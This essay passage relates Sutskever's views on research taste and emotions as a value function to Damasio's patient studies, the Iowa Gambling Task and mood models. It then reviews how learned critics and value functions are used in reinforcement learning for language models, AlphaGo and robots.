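Ilya Sutskever co-authored the papers on AlexNet and GPT-3, two influential neural networks. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, he described his research taste as an aesthetic sense of how AI should be, which he gets from thinking about how people are. He asks which features of the brain are fundamental. For example, he thinks the neurons probably matter because there are so many of them, while the folds probably don't. He looks for beauty, simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain, and the more of these he finds together, the more confident he becomes in what he calls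 a "top-down belief".

He relies on that belief when an experimental result contradicts his idea. He can't tell from the result alone whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. Someone who always trusts the data will sometimes abandon a correct idea because of a bug. A strong belief that something like the idea has to work is a reason to keep debugging.

Dunbar's biologists also blamed the method first, and a calculation shows when this is sensible. Suppose a correct idea fails in half of attempts because of bugs, and a wrong idea fails in 95%. Suppose also that researchers fix the bugs they find between attempts, so each failure is separate evidence. One researcher starts 80% sure of the idea and another 30% sure.

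| Failed attempts | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% |
| 1 | 68% | 18% |
| 2 | 53% | 11% |
| 3 | 37% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 2% |

If both researchers give up when their estimate falls below 20%, the first stops after five failures and the second after one. Both have seen the same kind of evidence, and neither is unreasonable. A stubborn researcher's estimate would be the same in every row.

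Failures should also count more against an idea as the code improves. If careful checking after the second attempt reduced a correct idea's chance of failing to 20%, a third failure would lower the first researcher's confidence in the idea from 53% to 19%. A researcher who has ruled out every bug she can think of and still blames an undiscovered one is no longer treating the experiments as evidence about the idea.

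Sutskever explained why he starts with a high estimate of an idea, but not how many failures his belief should survive or what would make him drop the idea. His description therefore doesn't distinguish conviction from stubbornness. His record suggests that his estimates have often been good, but Patel asked him about taste because of that record, so he isn't representative of researchers with strong convictions.

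The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge persistence over longer periods. Defenders of a theory can always explain away a failure. After failing to find Vulcan, a follower of Newton could have said that the planet was too small for existing telescopes, then that a dust cloud hid it, then that a magnetic field disturbed the instruments. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if such changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, as they would have if astronomers had found the dust cloud, and degenerating if they only protect the theory. A researcher can ask herself whether her last few excuses led to any predictions that she then checked.

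Even this test can take longer than a career. In 1815, William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but purer samples gave the same result, and by Lakatos's standard the programme was doing badly. About a century later, physicists and chemists showed that the supporters had been right to expect whole numbers, although nearly all their defences of the idea had been wrong. Chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, roughly three quarters with a weight near 35 and one quarter with a weight near 37.

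A scientific field can tolerate some people like this, provided they don't all persist with the same idea. When Patel asked Sutskever what many copies of Sutskever could achieve, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. If everyone shares one taste, as Hossenfelder thinks happened in parts of physics, nobody works on the ideas they all find unpromising. If tastes vary, some researchers will have pursued the right idea by the time the evidence settles the question, though that may be too late for them to learn from it. Prout died in 1850, more than sixty years before the discovery of isotopes explained his whole numbers.

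## Emotions as a value function

Feelings accompany most of the judgements described so far. The student is excited about one idea, bored by another, and uneasy about a control she skipped. In the interview where he described his research taste, Ilya Sutskever also suggested that feelings like these act as a value function. If he is right, evolution supplies part of the dense signal that people learn from.

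### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever told Patel about a man who had lost his emotions through a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate, could solve small puzzles, and seemed fine on tests. But he had become extremely bad at making decisions. He took hours to choose socks and managed his money badly.

Emotions must therefore help people make decisions in some way that such tests don't measure. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, which he would have used to estimate how each choice was likely to turn out. Sutskever agreed, but made the more cautious claim that emotions might modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution has built in. In this weaker version, emotions adjust people's estimates of what is worth doing, but other parts of the mind may produce most of the estimate.

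Patel was impressed that emotions could be so useful and yet so simple. Sutskever thought they might be useful because they are simple, since simple mechanisms work in a broad range of situations. In his view, people inherited most of their emotions from earlier mammals, with small adjustments and some extra social feelings, and these emotions still work in the modern world because they are simple. They can also mislead people, as when hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide where food is plentiful.

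He had doubts about the comparison. He didn't think machine learning had a good equivalent of emotion, since value functions played only a small part in the training methods of the time. He also thought a language model might acquire the same ability from pre-training, its initial training on a vast amount of text, but he wasn't sure.

His other example was a teenager learning to drive. Nobody scores each turn of the wheel, yet about ten hours of practice are enough. Sutskever attributes this to a value function, which lets her sense immediately how badly she is driving. But she can also see the car drifting towards the kerb, and after years as a passenger she knows what good driving looks like, much as the young finch knows its tutor's song. The feeling may make her want to correct the drift, but the evidence and the standard come from elsewhere. A first-year doctoral student has less evidence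 of how her work is going and knows less about what good work looks like.

People learn mathematics and programming well, although their distant ancestors did neither. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better general method of learning rather than a complicated store of inherited knowledge. If so, an evolved emotion is unlikely to contain information about what makes a good experiment. It would have to respond to something general, such as confusion or failure, and the student would have to learn when to feel it.

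### Damasio's patient

Sutskever didn't name the man, who closely resembles "Elliot", a patient the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a brain tumour from Elliot, along with the frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Afterwards, his IQ was still in the superior range, and his memory, language and attention were normal. But he needed prompting to get ready for work, and once there he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and several others, went bankrupt after putting all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice.

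Damasio first focused on Elliot's reasoning and only later noticed how little Elliot seemed to feel. Elliot talked about the ruin of his life as calmly as if he were a spectator. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did.

He was not quite as emotionless as the man in Sutskever's version, since he had a quiet sense of humour and rare, brief flashes of anger. The story about the socks is much like one about another of Damasio's patients, who had similar brain damage. This patient spent most of half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next visit, considering his other engagements and even the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

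Elliot also did well on tests that resembled his real difficulties. One asked what a person might do to stop a spouse from getting angry about a broken flower pot, and another asked how someone new to a neighbourhood could make friends. He suggested as many good options as healthy people did and considered consequences better than they did. At the end of one session, he listed plenty of workable options and then added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

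In terms of Sutton's four-part agent, Elliot still had his model of the world but seemed to have lost his value function. He could predict where each action would lead, but he couldn't decide which outcome he preferred. Damasio suspected that Elliot's lack of feeling kept him from assigning different values to his options. If every state has the same value and γ = 1, the temporal-difference error is zero at every step until a reward arrives, so the learner can't tell a good step from a bad one. This would fit Damasio's observation that Elliot did not learn from his mistakes.

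But equal values explain Elliot's endless deliberation better than they explain his bankruptcy. Someone who is indifferent between his options has no reason to prefer a disreputable partner. Elliot may have gone bankrupt because he gave too little weight to the future. His worst damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) cites a study in which patients with damage there discounted delayed rewards unusually steeply. If a project will bring a reward of 100 in ten years, it is worth about 35 today with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, and about 3 with a factor of 0.7. Someone with the higher factor would turn down an immediate 10 and wait, while someone with the lower factor would take the 10 and could ruin his prospects this way even if he made decisions quickly.

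The loss of emotion also may not have caused the bad decisions. Damasio's group found both problems in all twelve patients they had studied with this type of damage, but the same injury could have destroyed two separate abilities that depend on neighbouring tissue. Schneider and Koenigs describe later studies in which patients with damage to this area had normal emotional responses when researchers induced different moods, and felt normal regret when they lost a gamble.

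Antoine Bechara and Damasio suggested that the area might be necessary for feelings about events a person anticipates, but not about events as they happen. This is close to the distinction between value and reward. A patient with damage there would be upset to lose money but would not dread losing it beforehand, so dread couldn't stop him from taking the risk.

Feeling less can even be an advantage. One of Damasio's patients was driving to the laboratory on icy roads when a woman ahead of him skidded, panicked, braked and slid into a ditch. He drove calmly over the same patch of ice. He could evidently judge his own driving without fear, which makes Sutskever's learner driver a less convincing example. Still, the patient had presumably learned to drive before his brain damage, and emotion may matter more for learning a skill than for using it.

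### The gambling task

Damasio explains these cases with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a choice once ended badly and left a person with a racing heart and a tight stomach. When she considers a similar choice, some of that bodily state returns as a marker and puts her off before she has reasoned it through. In the same way, a good outcome makes similar choices more attractive. She may not notice the marker, and her brain may simulate the bodily state rather than produce it, which Damasio calls an "as if" mechanism.

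Damasio compares this preselection to Poincaré's account of how useless combinations of ideas never reach the mathematician's awareness. But he says his own evidence covers only personal and social choices. He considers it plausible that evolution adapted the same machinery for other kinds of decision, including scientific ones. That is a guess, and it concerns the area where Sutskever's argument would matter for research.

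In 1994, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to reproduce the patients' difficulties in the laboratory. Players start with play money and draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks differ. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a loss.

| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
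|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Deck B is especially tempting because after nine cards without a loss, a player is $900 ahead, compared with $450 for deck D. She has to experience the large loss and remember it well enough to resist the $100 gains that follow.

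Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. Electrodes on their skin also begin to detect slight sweating before they draw from a bad deck. According to Schneider and Koenigs, patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show this reaction. The sweating seems to be a somatic marker that helps healthy players avoid the bad decks.

Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that healthy players started choosing the better decks before they could say which ones were better. If so, a feeling was guiding them before their reasoning could. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail during the game and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Bechara and colleagues replied that markers don't have to be unconscious, and that some patients still chose the bad decks after working out which ones were bad. The reply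 is fair, since *Descartes' Error* already allowed for conscious markers. But if healthy players know which decks are better, their good choices are no longer evidence that a bodily signal guided them.

In a 2006 review, Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence questioned what the sweating means. The bad decks have larger gains and larger losses, so players may simply be reacting to the higher stakes. They also found little evidence that the bodily reaction causes the choice. People with high spinal injuries, whose brains receive less information from their bodies, have played the game normally. Supporters can answer that the "as if" mechanism makes up for the missing signals, but this makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because normal play no longer counts against it.

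The patients may also play poorly because they have trouble changing their minds. The early cards in decks A and B bring gains without losses, so players first learn to like these decks and then have to learn to avoid them. Patients with ventromedial damage are bad at this in other tasks too. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks produced losses early on, the patients chose about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues replied that a missing emotional signal could be the reason patients find it hard to change their minds. If so, the game alone can't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same poor play.

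The evidence that the damage disrupts valuation is much stronger. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 people in which poor performance on the gambling task was most strongly associated with damage to this area. In other experiments, patients with such damage made inconsistent choices, such as choosing one item over a second and the second over a third, but the third over the first. They also kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. People therefore seem to have something like a value function that brain damage can impair while leaving general intelligence intact, though researchers still dispute whether it works through emotion.

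### Happiness and mood

Researchers have also compared the feelings of healthy people directly with the quantities in reinforcement learning. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) had people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and every few trials asked how happy they were at that moment. The model that explained their answers was

happiness = w₀ + Σⱼ λ^(t−j) (w₁Cⱼ + w₂Eⱼ + w₃δⱼ).

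Here t is the current trial and j runs over the trials so far. Cⱼ is the sure amount if the person took it. If she gambled instead, Eⱼ is the average payout of the gamble, and δⱼ is the actual payout minus that average. The weights w set the baseline and the influence of each term, and λ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count less.

Suppose a gamble pays $10 or nothing with equal chances. Its average payout is $5, so a win gives a prediction error of +$5. If the chance of winning is 90%, the average is $9 and a win gives an error of only +$1. People's happiness depended on recent expectations and errors like these, not on how much they had earned so far. The pattern also held in more than 18,000 people who played on their smartphones.

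Happiness in this experiment behaves more like a temporal-difference error than a value function. Hope and dread are closer to value because they concern what is still to come, while delight and disappointment respond to a change in what is expected. If the student has long expected her project to work, her value estimate is high but she has little reason for delight. If her colleague's hopeless project suddenly improves, he may be happier than she is, even though his chances are still worse.

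In a further proposal, Eran Eldar and colleagues (2016) treated mood as a running estimate of whether things are getting better. A simple version is

m ← m + η(δ − m),

where m is mood, δ is the latest prediction error and η sets how fast mood changes. Mood then affects how good the next result seems. If r is the actual reward, the learner might experience it as r + bm, where b is the strength of the effect.

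This can be useful when the causes of success are connected. If several fruit trees have more fruit than expected in spring, the other trees probably will too. A good mood raises the animal's expectations of all the other trees before it visits them. Likewise, if a better incubator improves three of the student's experiments, she has some reason to be optimistic about the fourth.

Suppose her mood starts at zero, η is 0.2, b is 1, and each of the three experiments gives an error of +0.20. Her mood rises to 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10, and an ordinary result worth 0.50 feels like 0.60. If the good results come from the incubator, the adjustment anticipates a real improvement. But if her good mood comes from winning a travel grant, the same adjustment makes a mediocre pilot look promising. She will also come to expect too much, so normal results will later disappoint her. Her mood will then fall, and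 good experiments may start to look bad. Eldar and colleagues suggested that a strong effect of this kind could contribute to mood disorders.

One risk for a researcher is that mood carries information from one project to another without a record of its source. The laboratory tasks also give results within seconds. They show that people's feelings follow prediction errors, but the feelings may not cause the learning, because the same errors could produce both.

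### Emotions in scientific work

Scientists' accounts of their work contain plenty of emotion. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted the emotion words in *The Double Helix*, James Watson's memoir of how he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. He found more than 200, and over half described Watson's own feelings.

The count shows that Watson remembered the work as emotional, or at least chose to describe it that way. He published the book in 1968, fifteen years after the discovery, and wrote it for a wide audience. He also knew by then which ideas had succeeded, so he may have remembered more excitement about those. A survey of scientists at work could avoid relying on memory, but it would only measure how often they feel excited or frustrated, not whether they are excited about the right ideas.

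One episode in the memoir is more informative because the feeling came before the correction. Watson was thrilled by a structure in which each of the four bases in DNA pairs with another of its own kind. The next day, the chemist Jerry Donohue told him that he had copied the wrong forms of the bases from a textbook. Watson soon found the correct pairs by using the forms Donohue recommended. His excitement had come from a wrong idea, as Poincaré's feeling of certainty sometimes did, and it lasted only a day because Donohue shared his office and could correct him.

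If a scientist recorded how excited she was about each project before knowing the results, researchers could check whether her excitement predicts success better than her stated estimate of the odds, and whether it becomes more accurate with experience. Even accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the emotion influences her choices. Experimenters could test that by changing her mood through something unrelated to the projects and observing whether she then chooses different ones. An effect would confirm that mood influences her choices, but it would also show how emotion can mislead her, since the mood had nothing to do with the projects.

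### Innate reward and learned value

One difficulty with Sutskever's proposal is that the word "emotion" covers both reward and value. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates the two in *Reward Function Design*. On his account, the brain has an innate reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, and a learned value function that people use to make plans. The two can conflict, as when many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some also take a medicine that blocks the drug's pleasant effects, which in effect changes their reward function to match their values.

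Evolution cannot have made it innately rewarding to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Byrnes guesses that mathematicians want to prove it because a proof would relieve their confusion and win them admiration, and that both are innately rewarding. If so, the wish to prove the hypothesis is a learned value.

People can also receive these rewards just by thinking. If the student realises an hour after a meeting that her supervisor's odd remark was a compliment, she feels the reward then, although nothing new has happened. Byrnes thinks people reward themselves by imagining how others would see them, perhaps thousands of times a day, and experience this as pride. The student who adds a tedious control may feel a little of her supervisor's approval before he has heard about it.

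Imagined approval is a dense reward that comes before anyone has judged the work, so it supports the view that people supply most of their own reward. It also suggests how a laboratory's standards could become part of the signal. The student's wish for approval comes from evolution, but she learns from her supervisor what a good control looks like. As she learns what he respects, the approval she imagines becomes a better guide.

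Byrnes's theory is speculative, and neuroscientists disagree about how far the brain works by reinforcement learning. If he is right, both rewards can mislead researchers. A wrong explanation can relieve confusion as much as a correct one, at least until an experiment contradicts it. Imagined admiration rewards work that would impress people, including work with errors they wouldn't notice, and a student who admires the wrong people could be proud of bad habits.

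An emotion is also more than the single number a value function produces. Suppose a failed check lowers the student's estimate of success from 0.30 to 0.15. If she feels confused, she may reread the data. If she feels anxious, she may repeat the control, and if she is bored, she may start something else. The value falls by the same amount in each case, but the feeling also directs her attention and suggests what to do. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, propose something similar for feelings about one's own thinking, such as confidence. In their theory, how good or bad the feeling is reflects how fast the person expects her prediction errors to shrink, and the feeling also includes a set of actions to take. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a commentary on the conversation with Patel, warns more generally against rushing to overly simple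 theories of human behaviour and thought.

The distinction between reward and value also makes Sutskever's doubt about pre-training more precise. A language model could learn from researchers' writing which situations call for unease. Text only describes the innate part, but if that part is as simple as Sutskever believes, developers might be able to supply it separately. A model that can explain why a missing control is worrying but carries on without adding it would be in much the same position as Elliot.

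## Learned value functions in machines

Developers can train a value function directly, so a machine doesn't need emotions to have one. Programs with trained value functions surpassed the best human players of Go and chess. Most reasoning models of the past two years, however, learned without one.

### Training a critic beside a policy

When a language model learns by reinforcement, each token it writes is an action. The critic usually starts as a second copy of the model. Developers replace the copy's last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number after each token. This number is a prediction of the final reward.

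The two networks then learn from the same attempts. The policy writes a complete solution, and a checker gives the solution a reward R of 1 or 0. The critic adjusts its predictions to reduce the squared error (V(s) − R)². Each token gets a score, called its advantage, for how much better or worse the attempt went than the critic predicted. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

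A common formula for the score adds up temporal-difference errors:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the score depends on the critic. Suppose γ = 1 and a model attempts a problem that it solves a quarter of the time. It has a good idea, then makes a mistake and gets the wrong answer. Each step counts as one action in the table.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
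|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Finds the key idea | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Makes a slip | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0.10 | – | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At λ = 0, the key idea gets +0.45 even though the attempt fails. At λ = 1, the score is the actual reward minus the earlier prediction, so the idea gets −0.25 in this attempt. But 70% of attempts that contain the idea succeed, and in those it gets +0.75. Its average score at λ = 1 is therefore 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25, which is also +0.45. If the critic is right, the model can get this score from one attempt instead of averaging over many.

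If the critic is wrong, λ = 1 is safer. The prediction V(s) is the same whichever token a the policy π chooses next, so its average effect on the update is

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) V(s) = V(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that when λ is 1, a bad critic makes learning noisier but doesn't change the policy's objective. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors can push the policy in the wrong direction.

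### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Its policy network had learned from the moves of strong human players and then from games against itself. Its value network predicted the winner from any position. To choose a move, AlphaGo explored possible continuations, used the value network to help judge the resulting positions, and searched more among the moves that looked best.

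AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned from self-play alone and used its search to train the policy. For example, if the policy gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search then spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its effort on them, the search's percentages become the policy's new targets for that position. The value network learns from the results of finished games. As its values improve, so does the search, which then gives the policy better targets.

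The policy therefore gets a correction at every move. The introduction to *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, contrasts this with ordinary language-model training, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

This worked so well partly because Go has fixed rules. The program knows exactly what position a move will lead to, so it can search ahead without playing the move. It could also play games quickly, and AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate version, played 4.9 million in three days. Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took DeepMind a team of researchers and millions of dollars.

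Every game of Go also ends with a clear winner. Human players normally stop when they agree about who controls which territory, and play on if they don't. Jang describes this as a consensus between their value functions. Go programs don't need this agreement because they use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer can score any final position.

Self-play also keeps the results useful for telling good play from bad as the program improves. The opponent is always about as strong as the program, so each side wins roughly half the time. By contrast, a language model that starts on a very hard problem may fail every time.

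### Training without a critic

Early training of chatbots on human preferences also used a critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that for a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the data needed to train it take up 112 gigabytes, which doubles the memory required. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (late 2026) still gives the computing resources this extra network needs as a reason to avoid it.

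In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts. The model tries the same problem several times, and attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it scores +2.65 and the others score −0.38, so rarer successes get more weight.

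Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so the key idea and the slip in the failed solution above would both get −0.58. Karpathy criticised this kind of equal credit.

The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the probability that all eight fail is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. A critic trained on the same failures wouldn't help much, because it would learn to predict a value near zero everywhere. It could help only if it had learned from other problems what a promising partial solution looks like.

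GRPO nevertheless became popular because language models can usually solve many of their training problems from the start, and extra attempts are easy to generate. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), GRPO performs about as well as training with a critic and uses much less memory. The group comparison may not fully explain this success. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that older methods also work surprisingly well on language models, and that group averages generally can't replace a critic in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

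### DeepSeek's doubt and Sutskever's reply

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the model that made this approach famous. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that critics are badly suited to long reasoning because it is hard to predict the final reward from a partial response when the only feedback comes at the end. As responses get longer, the model also reflects and revises more often, so it may discard what it wrote early on before it reaches the answer. DeepSeek had tried to use a value model to guide a search, as AlphaGo did, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the value model was too hard to train for the system to keep improving this way.

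Patel put DeepSeek's doubt to Sutskever, who had just explained what a value function could do for reasoning. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and then concludes that it is unpromising, it could learn immediately, long before it proposes a solution, not to choose that approach next time. Sutskever called the doubt a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that such a value function might be difficult to learn but that deep learning could do it, and he fully expected people to use value functions in future.

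Value can still be defined when a model can revise its work, because it is an average over everything that may happen next, including the model noticing a mistake. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success and makes an error that it will catch nine times out of ten. If catching the error restores its earlier chances and missing it guarantees failure, the value falls only to 54%. Losing a queen in chess usually lowers the value far more. Revision therefore makes changes in value smaller and harder to detect, which makes training harder but not necessarily impossible.

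Sutskever offered no experiment to support his confidence. Other researchers have since measured how well critics predict, and their results partly support both sides.

### What ordinary critics learn

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained critics alongside models that solved school and competition mathematics problems. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and calculated the fraction of attempts that succeeded. They counted a critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that fraction. On the harder problems, the larger model's critic reached only 65% accuracy. For most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

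By a standard measure, these critics had looked good. Explained variance compares the errors that remain after prediction with the original variation in rewards:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R).

The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But a critic can score well just by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose the model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that knows only which group a problem belongs to scores 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81, though it can't tell a good step from a bad one. Similarly, a grant reviewer who has learned that safe projects usually succeed could predict outcomes very well but be no help to a student choosing her next experiment.

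The critics were also less accurate at later steps of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more. If so, the critics failed in unfamiliar situations, where a value function would be most useful.

The researchers then replaced the critic with direct measurement. Their method, VinePPO, returns to each step of a solution, has the model finish the solution from there nine more times, and uses the average result as the value. Each round of training took up to five times as long for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and twice as long for one with 7 billion. Even so, the smaller model matched the best accuracy of critic-based training in about a third of the time, and the larger model did so in about two thirds. VinePPO also beat GRPO. So better values do help, and a partial solution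 contains enough information to estimate them. However, the models probably wrote much shorter solutions than R1 does, with less of the revision that worried DeepSeek.

### Repairing the critic

*VAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, traced the failure of critics on long reasoning to mistakes in their training. For example, developers often built the critic from a model trained to grade complete answers, which gave misleading scores to unfinished ones.

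The usual setting of λ = 0.95 was another problem. It weakens the final reward by 5% for each token the reward passes back through, so only about 0.6% is left after 100 tokens. In a solution of several thousand tokens, the early part receives almost none of the reward, so the critic learns mainly from its own later predictions, which are also wrong.

ByteDance's researchers trained the critic on attempts from a fixed policy before the main training began. They then trained it on actual results, with λ = 1. For the policy, they set

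λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length),

which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The table gives scores on AIME 2024 for versions of a model with 32 billion parameters. DAPO is an improved form of GRPO.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without early training of the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
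| VAPO without adjusting λ for length | 45 |

Without the repairs, the model's answers became very short and it stopped reasoning. A developer who tried only the ordinary version could reasonably have concluded that critics don't work. Venkatraman and colleagues note that DeepSeek's comparison for long reasoning covered only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. In their experiments, a value of about 0.9999 did clearly better than 1, so the useful settings may lie in a narrow range that such a comparison misses.

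The critic probably doesn't account for all of VAPO's lead over DAPO. VAPO also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without this the score fell to 54, only 4 points above DAPO. Some of those 4 points may come from other differences between the methods.

### Critics that reason or see the answer

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that making an ordinary critic bigger doesn't help much. The critics they trained had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and all made similar errors. The researchers think a critic that must give a number at once can't do enough computation. To predict whether a half-finished proof will work, it may have to carry out some of the remaining steps.

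They therefore built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. In one example, it gave a calculus solution 0.6 after a correct beginning and 0.1 after the model wrongly dismissed a valid answer. This critic improved with size, and it was better at picking the best of several continuations:

| Continuations | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
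| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The benefit to the policy was smaller. Across six mathematics tests, a model trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary critic with early training and 50.2% for GRPO. GRPO did better on one of the six. Each round also took about 2.1 times as much computation as training with an ordinary critic. The small gain suggests that the quality of the critic was not the main limit on these models, at least on problems with checkable answers.

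In the same experiments, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was a surprisingly poor critic. Its mean squared error was 0.129, even when the researchers told it the size and average success rate of the model it was judging. A trained critic with 8 billion parameters had an error of 0.051. Judging value takes more than knowing mathematics, because value depends on who will continue the work. A half-finished proof that an expert would almost certainly complete may be hopeless for a beginner. A supervisor can similarly misjudge a project by calling it promising because she could finish it herself.

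Venkatraman and colleagues made the critic's task easier by giving it information that the policy didn't have. In one experiment, a model filled in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time, and the critic was given the solution. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move, but this one only had to compare the move with the solution. The improvement was the largest in their four experiments. In another experiment, the critic was given the model's other attempts at the same problem and their results. Critics with extra information did best in every experiment. Ordinary critics beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, fell slightly short of it on a programming task, and did badly on Sudoku.

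They also combined the two approaches by using

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other attempts + ρ × critic's prediction.

Training starts with ρ = 0, and ρ rises as the critic becomes more accurate. In a second set of experiments, this method did better than the critic alone on all four tasks. It did better than the group average on two tasks, roughly matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku.

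The tests used only models with about 4 billion parameters and measured success during training, not on separate problems. The critics also needed extra processors. Using critics for long reasoning no longer seems like a mistake, but nobody has yet shown that they help the largest models enough to justify the extra processors.

### A robot's estimate of progress

A critic is more useful for a robot, because a robot can't easily generate thousands of attempts. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that controls robots in tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A critic learns from these labels to predict from camera images how many steps remain before the task is complete.

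The robot loses 1 point per step, and the value is minus the number of steps remaining. If the estimate falls from 200 steps to 199 after one step, the temporal-difference error is −1 − 199 + 200 = 0, because the robot is progressing as expected. If the robot drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 230, the error is −1 − 230 + 200 = −31. The policy learns which actions went better than expected, and developers then instruct it to produce such actions.

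The company reported that this more than doubled the amount of work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The training also included corrections by human operators, so the gains can't be attributed to the critic alone. The critic's task was also easier than judging progress in research, because the robot folds one shirt after another and a half-folded shirt usually looks much like those the critic was trained on.

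### Speed and ability

Later in the interview with Patel, Sutskever conceded that a model trained by reinforcement learning could learn to do all the same things without a value function, only more slowly. The averages in the first table are consistent with this, since with enough attempts the model would learn from results alone that the key idea was worth 0.45.

But the number of attempts may be too small. If a method succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a laboratory can make only 100, it has about a 90% chance of never seeing a success. A student has even fewer projects in her career, so a less efficient method can mean that she never succeeds, not just that she succeeds later.

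Sutskever thinks a more basic problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described the human value function as extremely robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction. A better critic can't easily get around poor generalisation, because it is also a model that has to generalise. The critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested became less reliable as solutions grew less familiar. Shan and colleagues' critic did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem, including science questions, although all the problems had known answers.

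### What research lacks

A critic for research would have very few outcomes to learn from. DeepMind met a version of this problem with AlphaGo. When researchers trained its value network on complete human games, it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only a stone or two and share one result, so a game with 200 positions doesn't provide 200 independent examples. The researchers solved the problem by training the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

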